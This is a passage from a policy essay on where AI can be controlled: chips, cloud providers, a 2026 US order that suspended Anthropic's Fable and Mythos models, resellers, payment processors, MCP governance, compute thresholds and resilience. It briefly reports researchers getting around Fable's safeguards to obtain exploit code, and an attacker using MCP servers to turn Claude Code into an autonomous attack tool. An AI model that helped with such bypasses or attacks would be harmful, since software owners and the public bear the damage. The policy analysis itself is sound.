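| Deployers | Every organisation that uses AI | What an agent may read, spend and do | Staff using private accounts | Slower work |
| Insurers | Insurance companies | Which precautions a firm takes | Going without cover | Higher premiums |

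Chip makers and cloud companies are few, but they see little of what people do with AI. Deployers see far more, but there are so many of them that no single one can change much.

### Chips and computing power

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that exceeded a limit on computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's H100 exceeded both limits, so the company made a version for China, the H800, that did most AI calculations about as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The US extended the rules to cover the H800 a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

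Even a well-written rule mainly affects future models, because the chips customers already own keep working. Broad export restrictions may also push business into countries with looser rules, as Tech Policy Press points out, which would make it harder for regulators to see where models end up.

A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, but usually not what they compute. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some storage and AI services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data out and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

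Customers can also divide a job among several providers, so that each provider sees only an ordinary amount of work. This is hard when training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data very quickly, but easy with a thousand small agents. Checks by cloud companies are therefore better suited to finding a large training run than a patchwork of small agents.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

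A closed model is much easier to stop, because its developer can switch it off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software against attack. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

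The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. If so, the ability that worried the government was still available after the order took Fable away. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it says the government's letter gave no specific details against which to check it.

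The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Users got Fable back the next day. OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to limit GPT-5.6's initial release to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI didn't want this to become the long-term default.

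The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical information that foreigners receive, and it isn't obvious that letting a foreigner ask a model questions counts as exporting the model.

Lawful users faced serious disruption. Partners using Mythos to defend software lost access to it for two weeks, although they were presumably the people the government most wanted to help. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

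A made-up example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a filter interrupts 99% of those requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would interrupt 99 that belong to attacks and about 10,000 harmless ones. With Fable the interruption is fairly mild, because the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter that refused to answer would disrupt people's work more.

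### Resold access and open models

Attackers who can't get their own account can buy access from someone who has one. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Much of this software consists of harnesses that developers wrote to test their clients' defences.

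A laboratory can close a reseller's account, but the reseller can open another under a different name. Checking every customer's passport would make this harder, but it would also exclude some lawful customers and create a large store of personal data that someone could steal.

A laboratory also can't see how people use other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's misuse reports cover only its own models, so they probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Open-weight models give those attackers a reasonable alternative. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation cited in Lawfare found Kimi competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting weaknesses.

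### When a card processor sets the rules

Civitai is a site where people share image-generating models, many of which produce sexual images. It tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. In May 2025 its card processor dropped it anyway for allowing explicit AI-generated images, the news site 404 Media reported. That month Civitai also banned models made to imitate real people, which some users had used to make sexual images of people without their consent, and attributed the ban partly to new laws.

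Pressure from the payment processor worked faster than most legislation does, but it was not very precise. The processor objected to a whole category of images, most of them legal, and Civitai's users could not appeal to a court or regulator. The ban on imitating real people was easier to defend, but volunteers soon copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Civitai stayed open and looked for other ways to take payment, including digital currency.

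A tool server that charges through x402 doesn't need a card processor, but it still depends on the company that issues the digital dollars. The largest issuers can freeze the funds in an account, so they can intervene in place of a card processor.

Governments could also pressure the hubs directly. Another Lawfare article describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also describes a letter in which NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions. NVIDIA has a particular interest because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Removing a model from a hub would make it less convenient to find, but people would keep the copies they had, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

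American law may also limit such measures. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. An analysis in Just Security adds the practical objection that if American open-weight development were shut down, universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford to build their own models would adapt Chinese ones instead.

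### Who looks after the protocols

In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The new foundation's board decides on budgets and admits new projects, but MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. This arrangement makes it harder for one laboratory to change the protocol at its rivals' expense, but it also leaves nobody responsible for deciding what people may do with MCP.

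The maintainers could still make the protocol safer, for example by requiring the owner of a tool server to sign each version of a tool with a cryptographic key. If the bookkeeping firm sold its invoice reader, the new owner's signature wouldn't match, and the travel-expenses agent would stop and ask its user before sending any more receipts. That would deal with many of the silent changes that Kraishan found. But if the agent also asked whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake, users would soon approve everything without reading it.

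A signature shows who published a tool, not whether it is harmful. Developers can also keep using an older version of the protocol, and a private tool server doesn't have to appear in any registry. Mishcon de Reya describes a state-sponsored attacker who used MCP servers to turn Claude Code into an autonomous attack platform. MCP's maintainers had no practical way to know about it.

### Deployers and insurers

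A firm that uses an agent can decide which files it may read, how much it may spend and when it has to ask a person. These limits work whichever model the agent uses and however many owners its tools come from. They fail when employees get tired of waiting for approval and paste the company's files into a private account.

Insurers can require a firm to take such precautions before covering it, much as they ask a shop to fit an alarm. But an insurer that refuses to cover AI at all gives up this influence. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. A firm that can't get cover doesn't have to follow any insurer's conditions, so a wide exclusion could leave the riskiest firms with less supervision.

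### Systems that stay below the threshold

Many AI rules apply thresholds to individual models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. The amount of computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts.

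A threshold on training compute can miss a system that somebody assembles from parts. The 8-billion-parameter model that the bookkeeping firm might fine-tune took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, or 7% of the 10²⁵ threshold. Training fourteen different models of that size would take more than 10²⁵ operations in total, but a network made from them wouldn't cross any threshold because each model is counted separately. Adding up the totals wouldn't fix the rule, because fourteen models that sort photographs are no more dangerous together than apart. The danger depends on what the network can do, which no one measures before the parts are connected.

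The threshold also ignores anything that improves a system after training, such as the better harnesses in Starace's tests. Anthropic studied attackers who used its models and expects an attacker's harness to become the main sign of how dangerous that attacker is, because more attackers will ask for the same advanced techniques. A test of the model alone wouldn't cover the harness.

Firms might also split a system on purpose to avoid regulation. The AI Act treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but it exempts software that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the software builds profiles of people. Suppose a company sells one product that summarises CVs, another that compares skills with a job advertisement and a third that arranges interviews. A recruiter who connects them has an automatic hiring system. The product that compares skills would probably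 count as high-risk because it profiles applicants. The company could argue that the other two are exempt, and the recruiter may not realise that connecting them brought new duties.

It is hard to say how often firms break up systems to avoid regulatory thresholds. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) states that they do, but it takes this claim from earlier literature, and its own data are about students who drop out of university. The H800 is a better-documented case of a company designing a product to fit under a limit, though it was a chip, not an AI system.

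Regulators could instead test the assembled system where people use it. That requires somebody to be in charge of the whole system, as a hiring department usually is, but nobody is in charge of an open network of strangers' agents. For such networks, tracking trends in what groups of agents can do, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, seems more useful than adding another threshold.

### Four ways to act

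One approach is to act on the few concentrated layers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The June order shows that acting on these layers can be fast but has limited effect, since other companies' models could apparently do the same work. The main benefit may be time. If open-weight models are three months behind, keeping a dangerous new ability off the market gives defenders roughly three months to prepare, provided they have access to the model.

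Others would regulate uses sector by sector. An aviation regulator can test whether a landing system works however many models it contains, which avoids the problem with thresholds. But criminals don't apply for approval, and a general-purpose agent may book a flight, give medical advice and move money, with no single regulator responsible for how those actions combine.

A third approach changes incentives, for example through liability or taxes on harm. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and recognise that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. It also supports a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes banning open models, but argues that their developers should be required to reduce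 foreseeable risks. Such incentives work on companies with money and a reputation to lose, but have little effect on a ransomware gang or an anonymous developer who has already uploaded a model.

The fourth is to make society more resilient to misuse and accidents that nobody prevented. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is now attracting more money. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it.

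The NCSC's findings are good evidence for this view, at least in cybersecurity. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeed. If restrictions on closed models stopped only 30% of attempts, because most attackers switched to something else, successful attacks would fall from 50 to 35. If good practice blocked 90% of the original 50, only five would succeed. But if cheap agents then let attackers make ten times as many attempts, the number of successful attacks would return to 50.

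People have also known about good security practice for decades, but many organisations still don't follow it. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. One of its officials also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Resilience is a poor substitute for prevention where one failure could kill millions of people, because it is harder to recover from a pandemic than from a hacked payroll system.

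Resilience against attacks wouldn't do much about the slow loss of control in Critch's production web, because it involves no attacker. A broader kind of resilience, the ability to keep working without AI, might help. A company that can still operate for a week without its agents can switch them off much more easily, and so can a government whose officials still know how to do the work. But keeping those skills costs money every year, and competition would push firms to cut that spending, so this kind of resilience probably needs a rule or a subsidy.

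### Whoever holds the lever

A party with enough power to intervene could become the designer that the ecosystem lacks. Even an official who can only block a model's release can say what would make the model acceptable. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a president who vets models before release could extract concessions from the laboratories that are reasonable at first but later include restrictions on speech.

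The American system already gives some grounds for concern. The executive order of June 2026 calls for a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaims any licensing requirement. An analysis in Just Security argues that a compulsory scheme would need authority from an existing or new law. But ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable, which showed laboratories what it could do to them anyway. The framework was reportedly finished in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but the government didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

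When the rules are secret, it is hard to tell whether a restriction is meant to protect people or to punish a company. A commenter on Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for insisting on safeguards in the military use of Claude. That is speculation, but the government published too little for anyone to rule it out. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Serving US interests is a different aim from serving people in general, including the many who use Fable in other countries.

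Companies can abuse this kind of power too. A card processor can decide which lawful images people may pay for, and the owner of a model hub could make its competitors' models harder to find. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much a method lets an attacker do that other tools don't, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. Such a scale would make arbitrary orders harder to justify, but it would also let the largest companies define what counts as dangerous.

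Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), ruling that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

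A court hearing might take too long in a real emergency. The government could have the power to act first, under an order that expires after a week unless a judge extends it. In June, that rule would have required officials to show a judge their evidence by the 19th or let people use the models again eleven days before the controls actually ended.
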